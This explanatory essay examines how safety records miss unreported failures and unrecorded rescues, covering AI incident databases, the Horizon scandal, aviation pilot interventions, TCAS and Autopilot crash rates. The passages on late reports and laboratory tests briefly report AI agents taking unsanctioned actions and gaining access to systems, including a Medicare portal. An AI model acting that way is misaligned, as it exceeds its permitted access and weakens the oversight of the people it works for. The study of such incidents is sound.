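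Surviving ten near misses leaves a lot of uncertainty about the risk of war. If each near miss had a 5% chance of leading to war, the world would get through all ten about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% if the chance were 1%. Survival is likely in both cases, even though the risk at the next alarm is five times as high in the first. Astronomers can avoid this problem with asteroids by searching the sky for objects that might hit the Earth instead of relying only on old craters. The nearest equivalent for missile warning is to examine what would happen after an alarm, including who would receive it, which independent sensors they could check and what they could order before the first explosion.

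## How many failures never reach the public?

Most failures that never reach the public are missing because nobody notices them or because the people who do notice keep quiet. The most extreme case would be a war that left nobody to record it. In the hypothetical example of a million decisions, half of the failures became news, but for most automated systems nobody knows what share does.

### Six filters

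*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a harmful event must pass to enter a public incident database. One of its examples, a fatal driverless-car collision that a regulator investigates, passes them easily. In another, which never enters a database, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern. The table shows how each example fares at each filter, with some details added.

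| Filter | Fatal driverless-car crash | Unfair credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | A person dies in public | Each applicant sees only her own refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | Nobody was driving | Applicants blame their own finances |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Police and regulator keep files | The lender deletes the old model's logs |
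| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The regulator publishes its findings | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | Newspapers cover the crash in English | A story in a local language could escape the editors |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | A death clearly counts as harm | A statistical pattern may not count as an incident |

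Any one of these six filters could keep the credit-scoring case out of the database. A failure's chance of passing all six is the product of its chances of passing each one, given that it passed the earlier ones. If each chance were 70%, only about 12% of failures would reach the database. A law that guaranteed disclosure but changed nothing else would raise this to about 17%.

### Horizon: when people take the blame

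The British Post Office's Horizon system shows how long a failure can stay hidden at the attribution stage. The Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible for the shortfall. Many paid it out of their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them.

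A false shortfall created by a software error looked the same as a real one caused by theft. Subpostmasters couldn't see the underlying data that might have distinguished them, and some recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Each conviction could then seem to be further evidence that the software was sound and the staff were dishonest.

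The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The High Court ruled ten years later, in December 2019, that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Horizon's errors were recorded as crimes committed by people. Suppose branches report 100 shortfalls and the software caused 30 of them. An investigator who trusts the software will count 100 human failures and no software failures. Anyone who used that count to compare people with machines would overstate human failures and understate the software's, and would probably conclude that the software needed less human checking when it needed more.

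Similar disputes arise over AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model themselves.

### Who fills the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was created to give AI a shared record of accidents and incidents like the one in aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credits the aviation record with much of the growing safety of air travel. Expert investigators write the aviation reports, while the AIID collects documents from the popular, trade and academic press. By 2026 it held 1,460 incidents.

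The other large collections also depend mainly on published reports. AIAAIC is a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. In 2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024 and found that the top seven submitters, one of them listed as "Anonymous", had submitted about 70% of them. The news sites that supplied the most reports were mainly American and British, led by the *Guardian*. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents came from the United States. Reporting to both databases was voluntary, and neither offered an incentive to report.

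Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and warn that these incidents are not a representative sample. News media favour surprising or controversial events, volunteers submit only a very small fraction of what the media cover, and almost all the reports are in English. The database had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and the researchers suspect this may reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

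Even the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to its importance. McGregor expected it to show how much interest an incident had attracted. But one prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing, or when they ran out of time.

Slow harms are the least likely to appear in the databases. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones, which fits the news values described earlier. A hiring program that rejects slightly too many older applicants every week may never produce an event for anyone to report.

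The number of recorded failures also depends on which database you search. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, so these figures don't show exactly how many incidents each source contained, but someone who had searched only the AIID would have found far fewer than 1,331.

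### Twelve entries and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues compared database entries with an estimate of one kind of harm. They asked how often American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

The researchers estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's published test results, the researchers estimated that about 60% of its model's responses to such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, and that this share fell to about 8% by the end of the year. They applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot.

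| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

A few of the 2025 entries each cover many cases, so the twelve entries could represent from about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Even the upper figure is less than 3% of the estimate.

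The estimate is rough and probably overstates the harm. OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, so ordinary ones may have gone better, and a bad response doesn't always injure the user. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently from ChatGPT. Over time, database entries rose sixfold while the estimated rate of harmful responses fell by almost half. The estimate suggests that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation and that many more people were using them, although a reader who followed the entries would have thought that each conversation was becoming more dangerous.

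A database that misses many failures can also count others more than once. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit or a later feature article can make one event appear as several.

### What happens when failures become routine

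The number of reported failures changes over time with public attention. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database (AIID). People report more incidents when AI attracts more attention, but as AI becomes ordinary, each incident gets less coverage, so more go unreported. Trout and colleagues suspect that the second effect is much larger.

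This complicates the paper's own main result. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, and his co-authors built one index of incidents and another of usage for 2023 to 2025. The incident index combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts they banned. Incidents rose to 3.8 times their starting level, while usage rose to 19 times its starting level. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%, which they take as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable.

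The same fall would have occurred if the systems had not improved but the share of incidents that reached the record had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level. That would be a large drop in two years, but it is conceivable for a technology that went from novelty to office software. The companies' own figures err in the other direction, because they rise when a company looks harder for misuse and they include harms that it prevented. The fall persisted when the researchers left out any single source, so no one source produced it, but reporting habits may still have changed.

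Some real improvement seems likely, since the chatbot estimate is in the same direction and uses partly different data. The share of the 80% that comes from real improvement is unknown.

### What companies tell the public

A company usually knows more about its system's failures than any journalist, but it may have little reason to share what it knows. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents against companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In those filings, the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

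American law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot reply hardly matters to an investor in Google's parent, Alphabet. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that companies broke the law. Some may also have acknowledged incidents outside these filings. The public would learn little about the incidents from the filings alone, but all 1,901 came from the databases and were already public, so the figure doesn't measure how many failures companies have kept secret.

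Whether companies disclose a type of risk in their filings depends on who is harmed. For system failures, such as false output or security flaws, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, they did so in 2%. Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples from November 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had warned of the first kind of risk in its filings, but not the second.

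Official replies to incidents are rare too. Richards and colleagues checked 163 reports that AIID editors had tagged as responses from the organisations responsible. About 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response, and only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

Whether an organisation reports an event can also depend on how badly it ended. Mengesha and colleagues looked at data on cyberattacks against financial firms. Across firms of all sizes, 28% of recorded security incidents in one year involved a confirmed loss of data. Among large firms the share was 87%, and it rose to 96% the following year. Large firms probably deal with unsuccessful attacks internally, so near misses never reach the people who compile the figures. It seems less likely that large firms are that much worse at protecting data.

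### Late reports

Some failures become public only after a delay. In June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was disclosed in September. A Google model entered company systems in May, which was also confirmed in September. Anyone counting failures in August would have missed both incidents.

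Delays of this kind make the most recent months look safer than they were. Mengesha and colleagues therefore wrote their database search program to wait three months before treating a period as complete, but that wait would have been too short for the Google case. They add that articles often appear months or even years after an incident.

Older incidents can be hard to date. For 865 of their 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues had no date for when the harm began and had to use the date in the database. A sudden increase in such entries may mean that more failures occurred that month or that editors added more entries.

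### What reporting laws require

Laws could close part of the gap. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems, which include some used in hiring or credit, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues say that neither the authorities nor the AI Office has to combine or publish the reports. They also think the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

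California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires incident reports from only a handful of developers and only for extreme events, such as catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York will have a similar law from 2027. Neither requires developers to make their reports public. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specifically for AI.

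Companies do not appear to have to include usage figures in any of these incident reports. A report in California must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved a model's internal use. The EU Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release, which could involve collecting usage data, but it sets no method for collecting it. Even if every company complied, regulators would therefore receive a count of serious failures without the usage figures needed to calculate a failure rate.

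### A denominator from the laboratory

Tests don't have this problem, because the testers know how many they ran. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Assuming the runs were independent and allowing for chance alone, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The reported rate counts all 122 runs, not just those an editor found dramatic.

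The 8% rate can't be applied to AI agents' ordinary work, because the institute had switched off safeguards that a company would normally leave on. Testers also tend to choose situations in which misconduct is possible and informative, while many everyday tasks offer no opportunity for it. The result is better evidence of what a model may do if its safeguards fail.

Estimating a deployment rate from the 8% figure would require knowing how often comparable situations arise in real use and how often safeguards stop the action. The deployment rate could be far below 8%. It could also be higher for some uses, because an agent that works for days with access to real accounts has more chances to go wrong than one in a short test.

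### Putting bounds on the true rate

Even when nobody knows how many failures go unreported, researchers can often work out how high or low the true rate could be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests methods for studying incident databases, including the economist Charles Manski's "partial identification", which means reporting the full range of answers that the data and stated assumptions allow instead of choosing one.

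If u is the share of failures that go unreported, then:

true failure rate = reported failures / (uses × (1 − u))

Suppose that people use a system 10 million times and the public hears of 100 failures.

| Share unreported | Actual failures | Failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 80% | 500 | 5 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

If between 0% and 90% of failures go unreported, the failure rate is between 1 and 10 per 100,000. Raising the unreported share from 90% to 99% changes the rate far more than raising it from 0% to 50%, so the result depends heavily on the highest share the analyst considers plausible.

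Even wide bounds can be enough to show whether a system fails less often than people doing the same work. If people fail 20 times per 100,000, the system is better throughout the range, and more than 95% of its failures would have to go unreported to reverse that conclusion. If people fail 5 times per 100,000, the bounds are too wide to tell which is better. The human figure needs bounds too, since people's mistakes also go unreported.

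The lower bound holds only if all 100 reports are real, separate failures of the system. Duplicates or false allegations would make it too high. Uncertainty about usage widens the range further. If the 10 million could be anything from 5 to 20 million, the rate could be from 0.5 to 20 per 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100.

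The overlap between two incident databases can be used to estimate how many failures are missing from both, but the estimate will be too low. If one database lists 60 failures, another lists 50 and 30 appear in both, the second contains half of the first one's cases. If it also contains half of all failures, there must be about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. Incident databases largely draw on the same newspapers, so they overlap more than the method assumes, which lowers the estimate. Failures that never become news have almost no chance of appearing on either list.

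Checking a random sample of decisions is more reliable, but rare failures require a large sample. If auditors examined 100,000 decisions and found 4 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per 100,000, which is no better than the original bounds. A million decisions with 40 errors would narrow the range to roughly 3 to 5 per 100,000. The auditors would also need evidence from outside the system. Checking a sample of Horizon's accounts against Horizon's own records could have reproduced the false shortfalls.

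## Which rescues by people and machines are missing from the record?

Like failures, rescues go unrecorded, whether a person catches a machine's mistake or the reverse. Measuring whether people make automated systems safer requires counting these rescues as well as the failures.

Commercial aviation is a good place to try answering this question, because airliners carry flight recorders and investigators study every serious accident. Reviews of accident files link human error to up to 80% of accidents, and some people take this as a reason to remove pilots. In a 2016 paper on air taxis, Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want "full autonomy as quickly as possible".

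In a 2019 study for NASA, Holbrook and colleagues object that this argument uses only the flights that went wrong. They cite a 2013 report by PARC/CAST, a working group of regulators, industry and researchers, which found that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of ordinary flights. Most of these flights continue smoothly, and hardly anyone analyses them. PARC/CAST found very few sources of data on pilots or controllers overcoming a problem.

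The 80% should also be compared with the figure for safe flights, because pilots make errors on those too. When observers first sat in on flights at one airline, they recorded at least one crew error on 94% of them, and as many as 20 on a single flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because observers also note harmless slips, while investigators look for errors that contributed to a crash. But an error alone is evidently a poor predictor of whether a flight will end badly.

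The way investigators work may also raise the 80% figure. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, point out that pilots are often the last line of defence. An investigator who traces events back from the crash will soon reach something the pilots did or failed to do, even if the trouble began elsewhere.

### 157,000 interventions for each accident

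Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, combined the two percentages with data on commercial jets worldwide from 2007 to 2016. Those jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, meaning flights in which the aircraft was destroyed or someone died.

| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Crew managed a malfunction (20%), or human error contributed (80%) | 48,799,922 | 310 |
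| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| All flights | 243,999,612 | 388 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000. The same result follows from the rates, since there were about 629,000 safe flights for every accident:

629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) states that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time human error contributed to an accident. The article appeared in the magazine of ALPA, a North American pilots' union, alongside the union's campaign to keep at least two pilots in every airliner. The British pilots' union BALPA also cites the figure. In one set of slides, Holbrook fairly describes the calculation as "a thought experiment".

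The inputs are rough, but the details don't matter much. The 80% is the top of a range of 70% to 80% from reviews of civil and military accidents, and using 70% would raise the result to about 180,000. The 20% is a share of flights, so a flight on which the crew handled three malfunctions counts only once. Even if the 20% were ten times too high, the ratio would still be in the thousands.

A more serious problem is that most malfunctions would not have ended in a crash. According to PARC/CAST, pilots regularly manage malfunctions with checklists written for the purpose. A crew that switches off a faulty cabin fan, for example, has intervened, but the plane would have landed safely with the fan running. The 157,000 figure is therefore a count of interventions, and pilots prevented far fewer accidents.

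How much smaller depends on the share of these flights that would have ended in an accident if nobody had intervened. Nobody knows this share, but it is easy to see what different values would imply:

| Share that would have ended in an accident | Accidents prevented in ten years | Compared with the 310 involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 times as many |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | The same number |
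| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | About a sixth as many |

So 157,000 is more useful as a break-even point. If more than 1 in 157,000 of these flights would have ended in an accident without the pilots' intervention, pilots prevented more accidents by managing malfunctions than their errors contributed to.

If present-day airliners flew with nobody in the cockpit, the true share would almost certainly be higher than that, since PARC/CAST found that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots. Advocates of autonomy, however, propose aircraft whose software would handle malfunctions itself, so the relevant comparison is between pilots and that software. Software can follow many checklists, so it would manage some of the 48.8 million flights without help. It would also make errors, so removing pilots would not remove all 310 accidents.

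The calculation also leaves out everything pilots do besides managing malfunctions. PARC/CAST reports that crews face adverse weather on almost 60% of flights and complete only one flight in ten as originally planned. Some of this work must also prevent accidents.

### A rescue in the accident file

Software would probably handle malfunctions that nobody foresaw worst. In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had considered losing all three so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. With help from a United check pilot who was aboard as a passenger, the crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The plane broke up and burned, killing 111 people, but 185 survived. After other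 pilots tried the same approach in a simulator, investigators concluded that nobody could have landed the plane successfully.

This rescue was famous, yet it counts as an accident in any table like Holbrook's. Sarter and colleagues analyse 14 accidents, including this one, in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. Because they chose these cases for the crews' success, the cases can't show how often crews succeed. Their comparison of five accidents in which both engines lost power is more informative on this point. They find that the outcomes differed greatly, partly because of what the pilots did.

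### When the machine saves the pilot

Machines rescue people too, and some of their rescues are better documented than those by pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. Pilots of these jets can lose consciousness in tight turns, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16 result from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

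Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The two organisations developed the system with NASA, and their counts probably differ because they published them at different times.

These counts rest on individual cases. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes head-up display video of the fourth confirmed save. The pilot was unconscious, so he couldn't have recovered the aircraft himself. In the first save, according to Air Force Magazine, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep attack dive a split second before it would have hit the ground. Because Auto GCAS acts only at the last moment, the outcome without intervention is much less doubtful than in most airliner malfunctions.

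To judge the system from its twelve saves, we would also need to know how many hours the aircraft flew, how many hit the ground anyway, and how often the system pulled up when it shouldn't have. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but this is the developer's estimate and can't be confirmed from the twelve saves alone.

Airliners carry a different system, TCAS, which prevents collisions in the air. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals, and if two are on course to collide, their systems coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. There is no reliable count of aircraft saved, because most pairs that trigger such an instruction would have missed each other anyway. Researchers instead simulate many encounters based on radar recordings, with and without TCAS. European studies of this kind suggest that TCAS reduces the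 risk of collision to roughly a fifth of what it would otherwise be, although the result depends on how promptly the researchers assume pilots obey.

Researchers estimate how many crashes automatic emergency braking prevents by comparing the crash rates of cars with and without it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. In 2025 a partnership of carmakers and the US government reported that the reduction had grown from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for model years 2021–2023. Nobody can identify the drivers who avoided a crash, but the total is easier to estimate than the number of accidents pilots prevent, because many similar cars lack the system, while there are no comparable airliners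 without pilots. Police reports miss many minor crashes, and drivers who choose cars with extra safety equipment may be more careful, a difference researchers can only partly adjust for.

### People who overrode a machine that was right

Mistaken overrides seldom leave a record, but two are well known because they contributed to disasters.

The first was at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying the steam generators with water stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, thought there was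 too much water, and cut the flow sharply. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a fairly minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The second was a collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian airliner and a cargo plane were flying at the same height on crossing paths. The only controller at work was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board died. The rules at the time partly contradicted each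 other on whether to obey TCAS or a controller, and aviation authorities later made clear that TCAS takes priority.

People had made the same mistake before in both industries, with much less harm. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and the operators there also cut the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was undamaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that other operators might do the same, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island by March 1979. In January 2001, the crew of a Japanese airliner followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb. The plane narrowly missed another airliner, and the evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

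Mistaken overrides that do no harm may be common. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that pilots in American airspace moved in the opposite direction in about a quarter of the cases where TCAS instructed them to climb. Not all of these overrides were mistakes, since some pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and made their own decision. But few of the overrides would have left a trace without the radar recordings.

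### Reports and observers

Confidential reporting is one of aviation's two main ways to learn about events that don't end in accidents. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where pilots, controllers and others can describe a problem without their names reaching the regulator. ASRS received an average of 1,964 reports a week when Holbrook and colleagues wrote.

These reports mostly describe things that went wrong, but they often contain a rescue too. In one, an Airbus kept descending when it should have levelled off, and the crew couldn't control it through the autopilot panel. When a controller asked them to take down a phone number, they waited until they had dealt with the aircraft, and they later landed normally. An analyst looking for errors could code this report as distraction, high workload and loss of awareness. Holbrook shows that an analyst looking for useful behaviour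 would find that the crew briefed in advance, noticed the change and postponed less urgent tasks.

Voluntary reports can't show how common such events are, because they depend on someone deciding to write. Pilots told Holbrook and colleagues that they regarded coping with routine disturbances as part of the job, so few are likely to report it.

The second method, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), avoids this problem by sending trained observers on normal flights. They sit in the cockpit and record the threats the crew encounters, the errors it makes and how it deals with both. The airline doesn't use what they see to punish anyone. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain that LOSA focuses on how crews manage threats and errors because crews face threats and make errors every day. LOSA also supplies a denominator, since the observers record flights on which little happens. However,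 pilots may behave better when watched, and observers record good performance mainly in written notes, which are slow to analyse.

Flight recorders capture far more flights than observers could, but airlines tend to examine only those that crossed a safety limit. Holbrook and colleagues also examined flights that hadn't. They took 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet on the way to landing, and used an algorithm to find patterns that usually came before the excess speed. They then looked for the same patterns in flights that did not end up too fast. In some of these, the recordings showed the pilot resetting the speed or slowing the descent in time. This method can find rescues that nobody reported, although a recording can't show what the pilot was thinking.

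### Should safety researchers study success?

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has proposed a broader change. In the usual approach, which he calls Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. In his alternative, Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel argues that things go right largely because people keep adjusting their work to conditions that procedures don't fully cover, so researchers should study how people anticipate problems, monitor the situation, respond to changes and learn from experience. Holbrook and colleagues present the two approaches as complementary.

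One objection to recording successes is that failures teach more per case. Investigators of one crash may find a cracked part or a misleading light that they can fix in every aircraft of the same type, whereas one more safe landing teaches almost nothing. Information about successes is also expensive and hard to interpret, as Mumaw, Billman and Holbrook, who favour collecting it, explain in the proceedings of the International Symposium on Aviation Psychology (2021). An error or a storm gives an observer something definite to record, but a pilot who moves a task to a less busy moment may give no sign of doing so. The observer then has to guess the pilot's intention and when the action began and ended.

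Even very large samples may not settle what counts as good performance. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, of which only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival paths. The other crews may have been sensibly avoiding bad weather or drifting into bad habits, and the flight paths alone don't show which. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) found that sampling and other issues also complicated the analysis of a large NASA survey of aviation workers, though NASA had designed the survey appropriately.

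Counting an event among the "things that go right" because it ended well can also hide a failure. During a spacewalk in July 2013, water filled much of astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet and could have suffocated him. Water had appeared on the previous spacewalk too, but flight controllers had accepted that it came from a leaking drink bag. Because nobody had been hurt before, a little water in the helmet had come to seem normal.

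The best reply to the objection is that failures are hard to interpret without successes to compare them with. If every crew in a set of accidents had skipped part of a checklist, an investigator would need to know how many crews on safe flights skipped it too. A sample of a few hundred safe flights, rather than millions, may be enough, as in the study of landing speeds. Accidents are also now so rare that a safety measure can take up to six years to show an effect in the accident figures, according to estimates that Holbrook and colleagues cite. People could die in crashes while an airline waited for that evidence.

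It is much less clear whether Safety-II as a whole prevents more accidents than the older approach. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* reports that American Airlines and Southwest Airlines have programmes that collect data on good performance, and that the programmes' directors say they have seen results. The directors are not neutral judges of their own programmes, and their claim is hard to test because accidents are rare.

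### The same selection, opposite policies

Records of accidents involving pilot error leave out most of the errors that pilots corrected, and records of false missile alarms or AI incidents leave out most of the decisions that machines got right. People who use the first to argue for removing pilots, or the second to argue for putting people in charge of machines, are therefore making the same mistake.

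*The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) warns that engineers who see people only as a source of errors may design systems in which nobody can intervene. Conversely, someone who knows machines only by their failures might give a person the final say over every automated decision, including ones like the TCAS instruction to climb at Überlingen.

The Three Mile Island accident was both a machine failure and a human error. A valve stuck and a panel light misled the operators, who should have caught the problem. The emergency pumps also started correctly, but the operators cut their flow, a mistake that more automation might have prevented. To choose between more human oversight and more automation, we would need to know how often operators elsewhere had interfered with a safety system that was working, and how often they had stepped in when one was not.

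## What do self-driving cars show once miles are counted as well as crashes?

Self-driving cars come closer than most automated systems to having the records needed for such a comparison. Companies must report crashes to a federal regulator, one company publishes its mileage, and human drivers do the same job on the same streets.

### A broken ankle and 40,000 deaths

In May 2018 a Tesla Model S hit a fire truck at about 60 miles per hour. The driver, who broke an ankle, said she had been looking at her phone while using Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, complained that the crash was front-page news while the roughly 40,000 people who had died on American roads in the past year got almost no coverage. Ross Gerber, an investor who supported Tesla, compared 109 deaths in ordinary cars in a single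 day with none in self-driving ones.

Gerber's comparison leaves out the number of miles driven. By Musk's figures, American driving caused about one death every 86 million miles. If self-driving test cars covered 50,000 miles a day in 2018 and were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill someone only about once every five years, so a day without a death doesn't show that they are safer.

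*The Problem Isn't Media Coverage Of Semi-Autonomous Car Crashes*, a reply to both men from the car website Jalopnik, points out that local television reports serious crashes every night. It argues that reporters should scrutinise a new technology that companies were selling with little regulation. In its view, the driver's phone use mattered more than the broken ankle, because drivers had been trusting Autopilot too much since its introduction.

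In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was there to take over if needed, wasn't watching the road. US traffic as a whole averaged about one death per 86 million miles, and all the self-driving test cars in the country had together driven far fewer miles than that. One death is too few to establish a rate, but the mileage gave no support to the idea that news coverage was hiding a record better than that of human drivers.

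### Tesla's miles were easier miles

Musk gave a rate of one death per 320 million miles in Teslas. Jalopnik objected that there were far fewer Teslas than other cars. That makes the rate less certain, but it isn't a flaw in itself because a rate already accounts for mileage. A better objection is that Teslas were newer than most cars and had different kinds of owners. The figure also covered Teslas in general, so it was little help in judging Autopilot.

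Tesla later published quarterly crash rates with and without Autopilot. Goodall (2021) adjusted them for road type in *A Methodology for Normalizing Safety Statistics of Partially Automated Vehicles*. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which he treated as freeways, compared with 30% of other Tesla miles. In a large study of ordinary drivers, crashes were about twice as common per mile off the freeway as on it.

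Tesla's figures for early 2021 imply 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If cars using Autopilot also crashed twice as often per mile off freeways as on them, their rate would have been about 22 on freeways and about 45 elsewhere. Ordinary drivers did only 28% of their driving on freeways, and with that mix Autopilot's rate would rise to 38.6.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot, reported | Other Tesla driving, reported | Autopilot, adjusted | Other Tesla driving, adjusted |
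|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2019 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| January to March 2021 | 23.9 | 48.8 | 38.6 | 49.5 |

Adjusting for road use shrinks Autopilot's advantage from 51% to 22% in 2021 and eliminates it in the 2019 quarter. The adjustment is rough because the data on road use came from only 28 cars, many of them driven around Boston. It also provides little evidence about Tesla's current software.

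Even perfectly adjusted crash rates for driver assistance would reflect both the software and the driver, because a driver who takes the wheel in time keeps the software's error from becoming a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), adds that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Results for driver assistance therefore can't be applied to driverless cars, or vice versa.

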